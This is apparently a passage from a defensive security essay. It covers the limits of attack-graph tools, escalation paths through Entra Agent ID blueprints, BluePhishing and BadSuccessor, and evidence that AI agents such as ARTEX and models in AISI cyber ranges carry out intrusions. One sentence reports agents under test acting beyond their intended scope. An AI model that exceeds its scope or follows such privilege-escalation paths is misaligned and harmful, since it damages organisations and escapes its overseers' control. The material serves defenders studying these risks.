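Microsoft disclosed a similar attack on itself in January 2024. Midnight Blizzard, a group working for the Russian state, had read the email of senior employees. The attackers first guessed the password of an account in an old test tenant. An application in that tenant had high privileges in Microsoft's corporate tenant, and the attackers used it to create a user in the corporate tenant.

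SpecterOps' *Microsoft Breach* (2024) reconstructs what happened next. The attackers registered new applications, and their new user consented to them. The user needed no special privileges to do this, because the applications requested nothing that required an administrator's approval. The consent gave the attackers little access, since users cannot approve more than they have. But it created service principals in the corporate tenant, and the attackers held the keys to them in the test tenant. They then gave the new applications an application permission with full access to mailboxes.

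Someone who checked only the user's consent would have seen a low-risk approval. The danger came from a later grant to the service principal that the consent created. An attacker in AWS can similarly create an empty role and then add permissions to it.

Both attacks depended on a key in one tenant that worked in another. Microsoft owned both tenants in the 2024 attack, so its analysts could have found the complete path by scanning them together. ConnectWise's customers could not have done this because they had no way to scan the vendor's tenant.

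### Entra Agent ID

Microsoft's identity scheme for AI agents, Entra Agent ID, is built on the same foundations. Developers describe a type of agent once, in a *blueprint*, and then create a separate identity for each agent of that type. *Entra Agent IDs* (Bertram, 2026) divides the scheme into four objects, which correspond closely to those of an ordinary application.

| Object | Closest ordinary equivalent | Role and credentials |
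|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | Application registration | Holds the credentials for all its agents |
| Blueprint principal | Service principal | Represents the blueprint in one tenant and can create agent identities there |
| Agent identity | Service principal | Represents one agent and has no credential of its own |
| Agent's user account (optional) | User account | Gives an agent things that only users can have, such as a mailbox, but has no password |

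The agent's software first signs in as the blueprint and receives a token. It exchanges this token for one that represents a particular agent identity, then uses the second token to call other services. An agent identity can have both delegated and application permissions, and can inherit permissions from its blueprint.

Separate identities make it easier to limit each agent, trace its actions and disable it without stopping the others. But the shared blueprint remains the weak point that SpecterOps warned about, because anyone who holds its credential can obtain tokens for all the agents, including those in other organisations that use the same blueprint. If a vendor's blueprint has three agents in each of 20 tenants, someone with its credential can obtain tokens for 60 identities.

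Bertram describes four escalation paths that researchers have documented:

1. A blueprint's credential works in every tenant that trusts the blueprint, as ConnectWise's did.
2. An identity that becomes the owner of a service principal can add a credential and take it over.
3. Microsoft's limits on the permissions that agents may receive cover only part of what Microsoft Graph can do.
4. The limits do not cover Azure's separate system of roles for resources such as virtual machines.

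The fourth path shows why an analyst can't examine Entra ID alone. Suppose an agent has only minor permissions in the directory but can run commands on a virtual machine in Azure. If the machine has its own identity with powerful directory permissions, the agent can use that identity to take over the tenant. As with editing the build script in the first section's example, the agent runs code as a more powerful principal.

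Bertram's recommendations include creating a separate blueprint for each group of agents that should trust one another and keeping long-lived secrets off all blueprints. Separate blueprints reduce the number of agents that one stolen credential exposes. Avoiding long-lived secrets makes theft harder, but an attacker who takes over the system where an agent runs could still use that agent's access.

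### BluePhishing

An attacker can also get into an organisation by creating a blueprint and persuading the organisation to approve it, as Proofpoint's *BluePhishing* (7 November 2026) describes. Proofpoint argues that Entra Agent ID closely mirrors the ordinary application model and inherits many of the same opportunities for abuse. Criminals have long tricked employees into approving malicious applications, a practice known as consent phishing.

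In the new version, the attacker presents the blueprint as a useful AI agent. Once approved, the blueprint enters the victim's tenant, while the attacker keeps its credential elsewhere. The attacker can then create agent identities inside the tenant and act through them. Antipov (2026), in *250 агентов в облаке, и все с чужими правами*, stresses that this requires no stolen password. The headline gives a figure of 250 agents.

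eSecurity Planet's *BluePhishing* (2026) presents the technique as a demonstration by researchers. The headline of Fadilpašić (2026), in *New 'BluePhishing' scam sees criminals spoof AI agents to get access*, implies that criminals already use it, which goes further. A demonstration is enough to establish that the edge exists, but it gives no indication of how often people would approve such a blueprint or how much access they would grant.

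Ordinary consent phishing gives the attacker one service principal, whose permissions an administrator can inspect. A blueprint can create new principals after the approval, so a scan on the day of the approval would not list them all. Deleting one suspicious agent would not help much, because the blueprint could create another. To get an upper bound on the attacker's access, an analyst would have to assume that the blueprint had already created every agent it could, and that each agent had every permission it might inherit. TAC's fixed-point method requires a similar assumption about roles that an attacker could create in AWS.

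Microsoft announced changes to blueprints before Proofpoint's publication. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID Blueprint Registration To Prevent Unauthorized Agent Creation* (Nair, 2026) describes new defaults, planned for November, for registering blueprints and for agents' permissions. *Microsoft to Allow Users to Create Agent Blueprints* (Redmond, 2026) explains that ordinary users would be able to create blueprints unless an administrator turned off a new setting.

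Turning off the setting that lets a company's users create blueprints would stop an AI agent with an employee's account from creating one, adding a credential and using it to sign in after the company withdrew the account. Without that restriction, how much the agent could do would depend on the permissions it could obtain for the blueprint. But the setting doesn't cover blueprints created in another tenant, which is where the attacker creates one in BluePhishing, so the company also has to restrict who may approve applications and agents from outside.

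## Missing edges and false negatives

A scan of a customer's own tenant could not show who held ConnectWise's key, so every customer's attack graph lacked the first step of that path. Attack graphs miss real paths for four main reasons, and fixing one often doesn't help with the others.

| Cause | Dated case |
|---|---|
| Nobody has added the edge type to the model | Certificate attacks: public in 2021, first edges in BloodHound in 2024 |
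| The model has the edge type, but the collector did not gather the data | A certificate attack that BloodHound could show from July 2026, but only with a new collector |
| Each system has its own graph, and no edge joins them | The 2025 route from GitHub into Amazon's cloud |
| The path depends on a software flaw or another fact outside the permission model | A flaw in Entra ID that Microsoft fixed in July 2025 |

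### Edge types that nobody has modelled

*Certified Pre-Owned*, a whitepaper SpecterOps published in June 2021, describes attacks through Active Directory's certificate services, including one that lets a person obtain a login certificate in somebody else's name. SpecterOps also makes BloodHound, but it took about two and a half years to turn this research into edges, announcing the first certificate paths for the Enterprise edition on 9 January 2024 (SpecterOps, 2024). The delay was probably partly because the attacks are hard to model. Robbins explains that each one depends on settings spread across several kinds of directory object.

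Researchers number these attacks ESC1, ESC2 and so on, and BloodHound is still adding support for them. SpecterOps (2024) added ESC13 in May 2024. On 29 July 2026 it added one form of ESC14, in which an account that can write to one particular field of a colleague's directory entry registers its own certificate there and logs in as the colleague (SpecterOps, *2026-07-29 Release Notes*, 2026). SpecterOps' *Release Summary* dates support for ESC11 and ESC16 to 16 November 2026. A company that scanned an unchanged directory in June and again in December 2026 could therefore have found paths in the second scan that the first had missed.

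A more recent case involves the delegated managed service account, introduced in Windows Server 2025, which can replace an older account that a program uses. The new account takes over the old one's permissions so that the program keeps working. *BadSuccessor* (Gordon, 2025) showed that domain controllers chose which account's permissions to transfer by reading a field on the new account, without checking that a replacement had taken place. Anyone who controlled such an account could name a domain administrator as its predecessor and receive the administrator's permissions.

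Let $C(p,x)$ mean that principal $p$ controls account $x$. For a delegated account $d$ and every account $t$ in the domain, the missing rule was

$$C(p,d) \Rightarrow C(p,t)$$

An attacker with the right to create objects in at least one organisational unit (a folder of directory entries) could create a delegated account instead of having to find an existing one. Gordon, then a researcher at the security company Akamai, found users outside the Domain Admins group with the necessary permission in 91% of the environments the company examined. He found no sign that existing tools or practices treated that permission as critical.

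Far fewer than 91% of networks were open to the attack, because it also needs a domain controller that runs Windows Server 2025. Tenable's *Frequently Asked Questions About BadSuccessor* (2025) reports that only 0.7% of the domains in its data had one. In many of the others, installing a single Windows Server 2025 domain controller could have given ordinary accounts control of the domain without any change to their permissions.

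| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 April 2025 | Gordon reports the technique to Microsoft, which rates its severity as moderate and plans no immediate fix |
| 21 May 2025 | Akamai publishes the technique |
| 27 May 2025 | SpecterOps publishes a BloodHound query and defensive scripts |
| 12 August 2025 | Microsoft releases a patch |
| March 2026 | BloodHound's list of traversable edges has none for BadSuccessor |

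*Understanding & Mitigating BadSuccessor* (Sykora, 2025) includes a query for accounts outside Tier Zero that can change the permissions on an organisational unit, because those accounts could undo the defences Sykora proposed. The query does not list accounts that can only create objects in the unit, although they could also carry out the attack. SpecterOps lists no edge for the right to create objects there.

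None of the release highlights that SpecterOps published between January and November 2026 mentions a BadSuccessor edge either. By then the omission mattered much less, because Microsoft had changed Windows. Gordon (2025), in *BadSuccessor Is Dead, Long Live BadSuccessor(?)*, tested the August patch and found that the older account must now point back to the new one. An attacker has to control both accounts:

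$$C(p,d) \land C(p,t) \Rightarrow p \text{ can act as } t$$

This rule adds nothing to the reachable set because it applies only to someone who already controls $t$. The gap in the graph therefore closed in patched domains without any change to BloodHound.

The graph may still need more edges for the new account type. *The New Ouroboros Technique and How It Fits in dMSA's Security Model* (Gordon, 2026) describes how someone with permissions over a delegated account can inherit the privileges of the account it replaced.

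Such a gap lasts longer than the time from publication to coverage. The BadSuccessor path existed in a suitable network from the day its first Windows Server 2025 domain controller started, and anyone who discovered it before Gordon could have used it.

### Data the collector did not gather

BloodHound's July 2026 release can draw the new ESC14 edges only from data that SharpHound 2.14.0 collects. A company that updated BloodHound but kept an older version of SharpHound would have seen none of these edges.

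Bugs in collectors can also cause missing edges. In SharpHound 2.7.2, SpecterOps fixed a bug that had caused earlier scans to miss permissions on domain objects. Those permissions include the two replication rights behind the DCSync edge, so a scan could have overlooked accounts able to copy everyone's secrets. Another update restored edges for users and computers that keep an identifier from a previous domain, along with the access attached to it. A defender who saw those edges disappear could easily have mistaken the change for a real reduction in access.

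More often, the collector's account simply lacks the rights to read something. Besides local groups and sessions, an ordinary account normally cannot read several settings that SpecterOps describes:

| Data | Who can read it by default | What disappears without it |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate settings on domain controllers | Administrators of the domain controllers | Edges for ESC6, ESC9 and ESC10 |
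| Settings for NTLM, an older Windows login method | Usually administrators of each computer | Edges for attacks that trick a computer into logging in and pass its login on to another machine |
| The identifier of an Azure virtual machine | Usually administrators of the machine | The match between the machine's entries in Active Directory and Azure |

A scan by an ordinary account can therefore find some certificate attacks and miss others in the same network. Its results can also mislead a team about which risks to fix first. SpecterOps' *Privileged Collection in SharpHound* gives an example of two groups of attack paths, where the first looks more dangerous from directory data alone. A scan of local groups then shows that the second is the larger risk, because every user in the domain and in the domains it trusts is an administrator of a computer where the second group starts.

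If BloodHound cannot read the restrictions on certificates that let one person enrol on behalf of others, it assumes there are none, which is the right choice for an upper bound on what a credential can reach. But it draws the edges in the table only when it has the data, so a missing edge can mean either that no path exists or that BloodHound lacked the data to find it. An analyst judging an agent's credential would do better to assume that every unread setting has its dangerous value, or at least to mark the result as incomplete.

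The same problem occurs in AWS when an analyst starts with a limited credential. One credential might list the company's roles but not read their policies, while another can read the policies but not list the roles. In *SkyEye*, Nguyen, Ho and To (2025) argue that scanning with each credential separately misses paths that a program can find by combining what the credentials can read. Two agents that share notes could do the same.

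### Links between separately analysed systems

A graph of GitHub alone or Amazon Web Services (AWS) alone would have contained only part of the route that attackers took between them in 2025. SpecterOps' commercial product did not cover both until 2026. *BloodHound 9.0* (Kohler, 2026) announced automated path analysis for GitHub in April, and *SpecterOps brings AWS attack path management and AI to hybrid identity security* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that AWS followed in July.

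A Windows computer can appear under one name in Active Directory and under another as a virtual machine in Azure. Anyone who can run commands on the virtual machine through Azure controls the Windows computer, but a graph that treats the two as unrelated ends the path at the virtual machine. On 26 October 2026, SharpHound became able to collect the identifier that connects them. Reading it usually requires administrator rights on the computer, so a scan without those rights can still miss the connection.

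Matching people across systems is less reliable because their accounts often share no identifier. Since March 2026, BloodHound has let users create edges between systems by matching attributes such as an email address, username or hostname, none of which has to be unique. Two people called J. Smith may have the same username in different systems, so matching on usernames can create a false edge. Matching on email addresses misses a real edge if one person has a different address in each system.

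### Flaws and facts outside the permission model

In July 2025 the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a flaw in Entra ID that Microsoft later listed as CVE-2025-55241. When Microsoft's services called one another, they used a special kind of token to act for users. An older interface to the directory accepted these tokens without properly checking which tenant they came from. An attacker could obtain a token in their own tenant and use it to act as a Global Administrator in another organisation's tenant. Microsoft fixed the flaw within days of Mollema's report.

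No role, consent record or trust setting in the victim's tenant created this access, so even a complete graph of the tenant's permissions would not have contained the path. Adding an edge for every flaw that might exist would not have given a useful upper bound, because those edges would run from any outsider to every tenant, and each credential's bound would become "everything". A useful bound has to assume that the software enforces its own rules, so it does not hold when the software fails to enforce them.

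An attack path missing from the graph can also be a software flaw. Microsoft accepted Gordon's report of BadSuccessor as a moderate-severity vulnerability, and in August 2025 it assigned CVE-2025-53779 and released a patch. But the attack started from permissions that a script could read in the directory, so an analyst could have added an edge for it. An analyst who left it out as a software flaw would have missed a path that stayed open for almost three months after Akamai published it.

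Other facts outside the model, such as a password left in a shared folder, have no patch.

### How missed edges add up

A small error rate for edges becomes a larger one for paths. Suppose a tool models each edge with probability 0.95, independently of every other edge. Independence is an artificial assumption, but it makes the calculation simple. The tool sees a given five-step path whole with probability

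$$0.95^5 \approx 0.774$$

If the network has three such paths with no edges in common, the tool misses all of them with probability

$$(1-0.774)^3 \approx 0.012$$

The tool is therefore almost certain to report at least one path. But if the company closes every path in the report, it will have closed all three only if the tool found all three, which has a probability of $0.774^3 \approx 0.463$. In the other 54% of cases, at least one path remains, and a second scan with the same tool will find nothing.

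| Separate five-step paths | Tool reports at least one | A path survives after the company closes all reported paths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 23% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 54% |
| 10 | Over 99.99% | 92% |

A tool's report that a path exists is reliable, but a report that no path remains after repairs is weak evidence, because the repairs remove only the paths the tool can detect. A clean scan of a network that nobody has repaired is better evidence, because if that network had three paths, the tool would rarely miss them all.

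Real paths often share edges, so a repair may also close a path that nobody saw, as removing the agent from the Service Desk group would have done. The table's figures are too pessimistic in such cases.

In another respect it is too optimistic, because tools tend to miss whole types of edge. A tool without an edge for BadSuccessor misses every use of it. Suppose each of the three paths contains one BadSuccessor step, the tool has a 95% chance of modeling BadSuccessor, and it always detects the other steps. It then misses all three paths 5% of the time. If the three uncertain steps were of different, independent types, each with the same 95% chance, it would miss all three only 0.0125% of the time.

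Nobody seems to have measured how likely a directory tool is to detect a given edge. Doing so would require running several collectors with the same rights on a network whose real paths were already known. The closest evidence comes from AWS, where the best of the three tools in Bishop Fox's test found 22 of 31 known escalation paths, or 71%. If a path consisted of five escalations and a tool had an independent 71% chance of recognising each, it would find the whole path only 18% of the time.

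Nguyen and colleagues compared their own program with six published AWS tools on 22 scenarios that they wrote and weighted themselves. Such a test can show that combining credentials reveals more than separate scans do. Because the scenarios reflect the problem the program was designed to solve, the results don't indicate what share of the paths in a real account any of the tools would find.

### Edges that do not work in practice

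Some edges in a graph represent steps that an attacker can't take. BloodHound ignores firewalls and deny entries that could block a step, and Robbins mentions that a certificate server may be offline. Other false edges come from details that the model once left out.

Objects in a directory normally inherit permissions from their container, but an administrator can turn off this inheritance for an individual object. simondotsh (2022) found that BloodHound's containment edges ignored that setting. Deleting the affected edges removed the false positives but interfered with path searches. By March 2026, SpecterOps had classed containment in Active Directory as a non-traversable edge, so searches no longer follow it directly.

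Several later corrections follow the same pattern. SpecterOps split the single edge type for domain trusts into four. It also stopped SharpHound from counting disabled group policies, which are collections of settings for many computers, when the tool works out who belongs to local groups. For companies that use Citrix, a remote desktop system, SpecterOps added an optional setting to prevent false remote-desktop findings. With the setting on, BloodHound draws the remote-desktop edge for a non-administrator only if that person also belongs to an extra group that Citrix creates on the machine.

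These errors accumulate along a path just as omissions do. If each reported edge works with probability 0.95, independently of the others, about 23 of every 100 reported five-step paths will fail at one or more steps. A security team may spend days checking these paths, or withdraw access that somebody needs without improving security.

False edges can also distort priorities. Suppose a graph shows 40 accounts that reach Tier Zero through one server and ten that reach it through another, and the team has time to fix only one server. If the team ranks the servers by number of accounts, it will fix the first. But if a firewall already blocks those 40 accounts, the only working route, through the second server, stays open.

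An analyst who needs an upper bound on what a credential can reach should drop an edge blocked by a firewall only if the credential's holder could never change the firewall rule. The same reasoning applies to removable denials in cloud policies.

Defenders can also invalidate a simplification that was once reasonable, such as BloodHound's omission of deny entries. Sykora's main defence against BadSuccessor adds two deny entries to every organisational unit. If a company used that defence and then added its own edge for the right to create delegated accounts, a model without deny entries would still report paths the company had already blocked.

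### What each remedy leaves uncovered

Giving a collector more rights reduces missing data, but it cannot add edge types that the model lacks. OpenGraph lets users add those edges without waiting for SpecterOps. Defenders can respond quickly once a technique is public, as Sykora did with a query that appeared six days after Gordon's article. But Gordon had told Microsoft about the technique 50 days before publishing it, and during that time other defenders had no reason to look for it. An added edge also needs data, which for BadSuccessor means knowing who may create objects in each organisational unit. Akamai published a separate script to find those accounts.

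Analysts can review every operation a system offers, as Hu and Khurshid did for AWS, to look for edges before anyone publishes an attack that uses them. They need to know what each operation does, but Gordon found no official documentation for one of the two fields that BadSuccessor used, and worked out its meaning by experiment. The familiar right to create objects looked harmless until a new type of object made it dangerous, so analysts would have to repeat the review for every release. Even a perfect review of the intended rules would not have found Mollema's flaw, because the software did not follow them.

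Red teams, testers who attack an organisation with its permission, work on the real system, so they can find paths of any kind, including those that depend on a forgotten password or an unknown flaw. However, they only have time to try some paths. Reaching Tier Zero proves that one path exists, but if the team fails, it has ruled out only what it tried.

A company could also use such a test to estimate how much its graph misses. If the testers find ten working paths and the graph had already shown eight of them, the tool detects an estimated 80% of paths, though with only ten cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%. The estimate is valid only if the testers are equally likely to find a path whether or not the tool can detect it. Testers who start from BloodHound's output will mostly find paths that BloodHound can draw, so the company should withhold the graph until they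 have finished.

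## Whether AI search agents turn unused permission paths into attacks

Red teams have time to try only some of the attack paths in a network, and the same has always been true of criminals and spies. AI agents may remove that limit. The concern rests on four premises:

1. Most organisations have working attack paths that nobody has followed.
2. Those paths stayed unused mainly because attackers were short of time and skill.
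3. AI agents make time and skill cheap.
4. Defenders do not close paths as fast as agents can use them.

If all four are true, attackers will start to follow paths that used to be harmless in practice. A company could then no longer assume that a long or obscure route from a credential to its payroll system is safe.

### Paths that nobody has followed

Working attack paths are common, even if SpecterOps' figure of 70% of directory users is too high. Shevrin and Margalit's tool found many in a bank's cloud accounts. Those accounts were not yet in production, so presumably no attacker had used the paths.

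At AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, a language model found an unused path in a shared computing system. The path had five independent steps and let an ordinary user reach other users' programs and data. Finding it cost under £150 in model usage, and the whole project under £1,000. AISI's engineers could follow the path once they saw it, but they thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

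Nobody seems to have surveyed how many paths go unused, and a company can't rule out that an undetected intruder followed one. Many paths would stay unused even if attackers had unlimited time, because an attacker who has reached Tier Zero by one path doesn't need the others. Cheap agents could therefore let attackers enter many more organisations while most of the paths in each one remain unused.

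### What held attackers back

Permission paths have been easy to find since BloodHound appeared in 2016. If finding them had been the main obstacle to attacks, BloodHound would have removed it for anyone with an account in the network.

An attacker still has to get a first credential, carry out each step on a live system, recover when a step fails and finish before somebody intervenes. This takes skilled people, although they don't need AI. The attackers who went from GitHub into Amazon's cloud in 2025 gained full administrator permissions in less than 72 hours.

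BloodHound automated only part of the search. It finds paths made of edges that somebody has modelled, so an attacker still had to look by hand for a password in an old code repository or a forgotten supplier website with access to the main network. AI agents can help with this manual search and with carrying out the attack.

The effect of cheaper attempts is easy to state. Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt succeeds, $V$ the value of success to the attacker and $c$ the cost of the attempt. The attempt is worth making if

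$$pV > c$$

Suppose 4% of attempts succeed. If a specialist's attempt costs \$5,000, attacks are profitable on average only against targets worth more than \$125,000. If an agent can make the same attempt for \$50, that threshold falls to \$1,250. These figures are invented and leave out the risk of arrest, but they illustrate how cheap agents could make small organisations worth attacking.

Technical skill may already matter less than it did. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that orchestration, rather than technical skill, now separates high-risk actors from low-risk ones. The sample includes only people Anthropic caught misusing its own models, so it may not represent attackers in general.

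### ARTEX

Most of the field evidence concerns ARTEX, an open-source security testing program that appeared on GitHub in July 2026. It has no language model of its own, so an operator connects one and describes a goal in ordinary language. A team of agents then divides the goal into steps, runs tools, reads the results and decides what to try next.

The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (13 November 2026) traces malicious use to at least August. Attackers mostly connected ARTEX to Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, which are fairly cheap and did not visibly resist requests presented as penetration testing.

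The developer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies kept spreading. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet between June and late November. About 90% of them first appeared after the withdrawal. Some belong to researchers and red teams, so the count does not measure the number of attackers.

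#### Time to privileged access

Microsoft's October report on Storm-0940, the group it blames for the ConnectWise attack, is the main source on attack speed. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) reports that the group sometimes gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. The FBI gives the same figure but apparently took it from Microsoft, so it is probably not an independent measurement.

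Three hours is much less than the 72 hours of the 2025 attack, but the two times are only loosely comparable because the attackers and targets were different and the three-hour figure describes only the faster cases. Without a typical time for Storm-0940, or for a similar group working without agents, nobody can calculate how much of the speed came from ARTEX.

Microsoft also reported 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute. That rate is weaker evidence of what agents add, because a simple script can match it. Most of the attempts also failed. Microsoft counted more than 111,000 failed sign-ins on 11 October alone, which would take about 38 minutes at that rate. Account lockouts made up nearly 98% of the activity in the password-guessing campaign.

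#### Mapping what a credential can do

The FBI's November notice describes agents that automatically worked out the effective permissions of stolen Azure credentials by sending test requests, each of which took less than a second. Unlike defenders' methods, this doesn't require reading or modeling any policies. The cloud platform decides each request, so the response already reflects every denial and condition that applies.

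Such a test reveals only what a credential can do now. But if one of those permissions leads to another credential, the agent can test that one too. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FBI observed agents quickly changing requests that fail and moving straight on to new credentials. An agent that keeps doing this computes a reachable set on the real system, one principal at a time. It can follow an edge missing from the company's graph, such as a password in a shared folder, if it finds the password.

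In one Active Directory network, the agents listed over 110,000 objects. This is slightly less than the average size that SpecterOps gives for a domain or tenant, and BloodHound's collector has done the same job for years. The listing shows that agents collect the data for an attack graph, but not that they can use it.

The escalation steps in the notice are better evidence that permission paths were used. They include starting cloud machines under powerful roles and copying a domain's secrets, both of which graph tools can represent. Other steps relied on website flaws or passwords left in code. ARTEX is therefore evidence about intrusions in general, only some of which depended on unused permission paths.

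#### Exposed application secrets

Some attackers used agents to find their first credential. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX to search GitHub for the secrets of OAuth applications. Agents then used those applications inside the organisations that had approved them. The secrets were already public, and the applications already had their permissions.

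Jones (2026), in *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets*, adds that from 28 October attackers used a single network address to sign in to several tenants with leaked credentials that still worked. In one case they took further credentials and data from the victim's cloud storage. This is the closest match to the four-premise argument, because the attackers caused a breach through an access route that nobody was watching and that the owners had not closed in time.

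Agents can also reduce an attacker's costs by stealing access to AI models. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that Amazon found groups using stolen keys to pay for language models, which then searched for more keys. Those groups paid almost nothing for the searching, regardless of the models' list price.

#### How many organisations

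ARTEX has clearly increased the number of attempts, but the number of breaches is much less certain. In its November notice, the FBI first said that the ConnectWise compromise enabled access to more than 2,250 tenants. Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints a later version, which refers only to attempted sign-ins, in line with Microsoft's count.

CrowdStrike, a security company, linked ARTEX to an October campaign by Vapor Panda, a China-based group. The Hacker News reports that the group targeted more than 200 organisations and planted malware at nine of them, a success rate of at most 4.5%. That rate can be worthwhile for an attacker with enough targets. A team that could manage only ten targets by hand would expect less than one success at the same rate.

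The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gives the most direct official support for the argument. Its *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) states that programs like ARTEX lead attackers to target more organisations and pursue more varied attack paths. CISA had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure, but it gives no count and doesn't separate attempts from successful intrusions.

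On 5 December the FBI extended its warning from ARTEX to agent programs in general and added law enforcement as a target. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, notes that the FBI did not name the targeted agencies. The notice confirms that the activity is continuing but adds little evidence of how often it succeeds.

### Attacks on simulated networks

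Controlled tests can show whether a model can carry out a whole attack, which field reports rarely establish. AISI uses *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which an agent must reach a protected target. One range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, and AISI describes it as a simulation of a corporate network attack.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it in April 2026. In later tests it succeeded in six of ten attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. To finish 32 steps 60% of the time, assuming that steps succeed independently, a model must eventually get each one right with probability

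$$0.6^{1/32} \approx 0.984$$

An agent that succeeded at each step with probability 0.95 would complete a 32-step attack only 19% of the time. Long attacks are therefore hard even for a fairly reliable agent, but a small improvement in reliability at each step makes completing them much more likely.

The network in The Last Ones was small and weakly defended. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* explains that AISI's ranges at that time had no active defenders and did not penalize models for setting off alerts. AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

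The hardest is Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security controls. Its designers did not deliberately leave a route to the target, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models found a way in on every completed run without human help.

| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
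| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Zero Energy counts come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), which also reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in twelve runs are consistent with any true success rate above about 74%. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about \$50 (Antipov, 2026, *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI*).

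The result is strong evidence that a current model can find and carry out an attack that a network's designers did not plan. It also weakens the objection that only path-finding has become easy, because the models had to execute every step. But AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against cyber misuse, so an ordinary customer might not get the same results from the public versions.

A simulated network also can't reproduce everything that happens in a working company. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), a UK government post about testing AI for cyber defence, warned in June that tests in synthetic environments give a limited understanding of the real world. A success rate from Zero Energy therefore poorly predicts how often attacks would succeed against real companies.

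More computing power helps too. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on The Last Ones and on a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the computing power $C$ used during the attack:

$$\text{performance} \approx a + b \log C$$

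Each tenfold increase in $C$ added about the same amount of progress, and the researchers saw no plateau. An attacker can make more progress by letting an agent work for longer, but each further gain of the same size takes ten times as much work as the last.

The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton has tested models on attacks whose final stage is control of an Active Directory domain. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that a leading model can now carry out every stage against a real network by itself. It also argues that testing a model in isolation understates the risk, since much depends on the tools and software around it. Attackers have got results by combining ARTEX with cheap models, which fits this argument.

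### Blocked steps, noise and human operators

The FBI's November notice describes AI agents that tried several ways to move from other machines to domain controllers, but endpoint protection (security software that runs on each computer) blocked each attempt. A BloodHound attack graph of the same network might still have shown an open path, because BloodHound does not model such software. This supports the view that the difficulty of carrying out an attack limits attackers more than the difficulty of finding a path.

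However, endpoint protection did not stop every step in the notice. The FBI lists the theft of a domain's most sensitive key through replication, although it doesn't connect this to the blocked attempts. Agents also made lists of Windows machines that lacked one company's protection software. If a control covers most machines but not all, an agent may turn to the rest.

Agents are also noisy. The FBI found that ARTEX produces large amounts of traffic that may set off alerts, and Storm-0940's password guessing locked many accounts. A careful human intruder might make far fewer requests. The noise gives defenders an advantage if they can respond within minutes, but helps much less if nobody reads the alert until the next morning.

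The Hacker News reports that people chose the targets and supervised the runs in the campaigns documented so far. This limits how many separate campaigns a group can manage, but not how many targets each one can have, since a person can choose 2,000 tenants by supplying a list.

An agent can also act beyond its intended scope without an attacker directing it. In 2026, AISI reported that agents under test had done so.

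The evidence that agents help unskilled attackers is weaker than the evidence that they help skilled ones. The FBI states that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations, and small criminal groups do seem to use it. But Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups, including the established Chinese state-backed group Salt Typhoon, that use the program to speed up work they already had the skill to do before July 2026.

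### How fast defenders close paths

Defenders can run the same search, usually with better information. A company can give its collector administrator rights and access to every policy, and it can ask staff what a strange permission is for. An intruder has to discover the same facts through requests that may set off an alarm. AISI's five-step path is an example of defenders finding a path first, at low cost.

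Defenders are slower once they have found a path, because they have to check that removing an edge won't stop necessary work. The SpecterOps customer that closed every path the tool could find took about six months. AI may speed up these repairs, but someone still has to decide who should have access.

Attackers often have less time than this suggests, since a company can close a path long before anyone tries to use it. The time an attacker needs matters most when a credential has just leaked. If a company revoked a stolen credential after 24 hours, it would stop an attacker who needed 72 hours but not one who needed three. By then the faster attacker may also have added other credentials, as in the ConnectWise attack.

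Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026) makes the stronger claim in its headline that agents find leaked secrets faster than teams can revoke them. A GitGuardian employee wrote the article, and the company, which promotes automatic credential replacement, sponsored it. Microsoft's finding that leaked secrets still worked is better evidence, but it covers only secrets that attackers used successfully, so it doesn't show how many owners revoked theirs in time.

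The official advice is to automate the urgent part of the response. Constantin reports that the FBI wants systems to revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected machines automatically, and staff to review the decisions afterwards. CISA recommends containment steps that a company has approved and tested in advance. Automatic revocation can interrupt legitimate work after a false alarm, but a company can usually restore access more easily than it can recover stolen data.

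Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments after the Zero Energy results. This is sensible for any assessment that accepted a path because it looked too long or obscure to exploit. Defenders are probably too slow in most organisations today, but they could change that by putting more effort into removing access before an attack.

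### Speed, scale and new edge types

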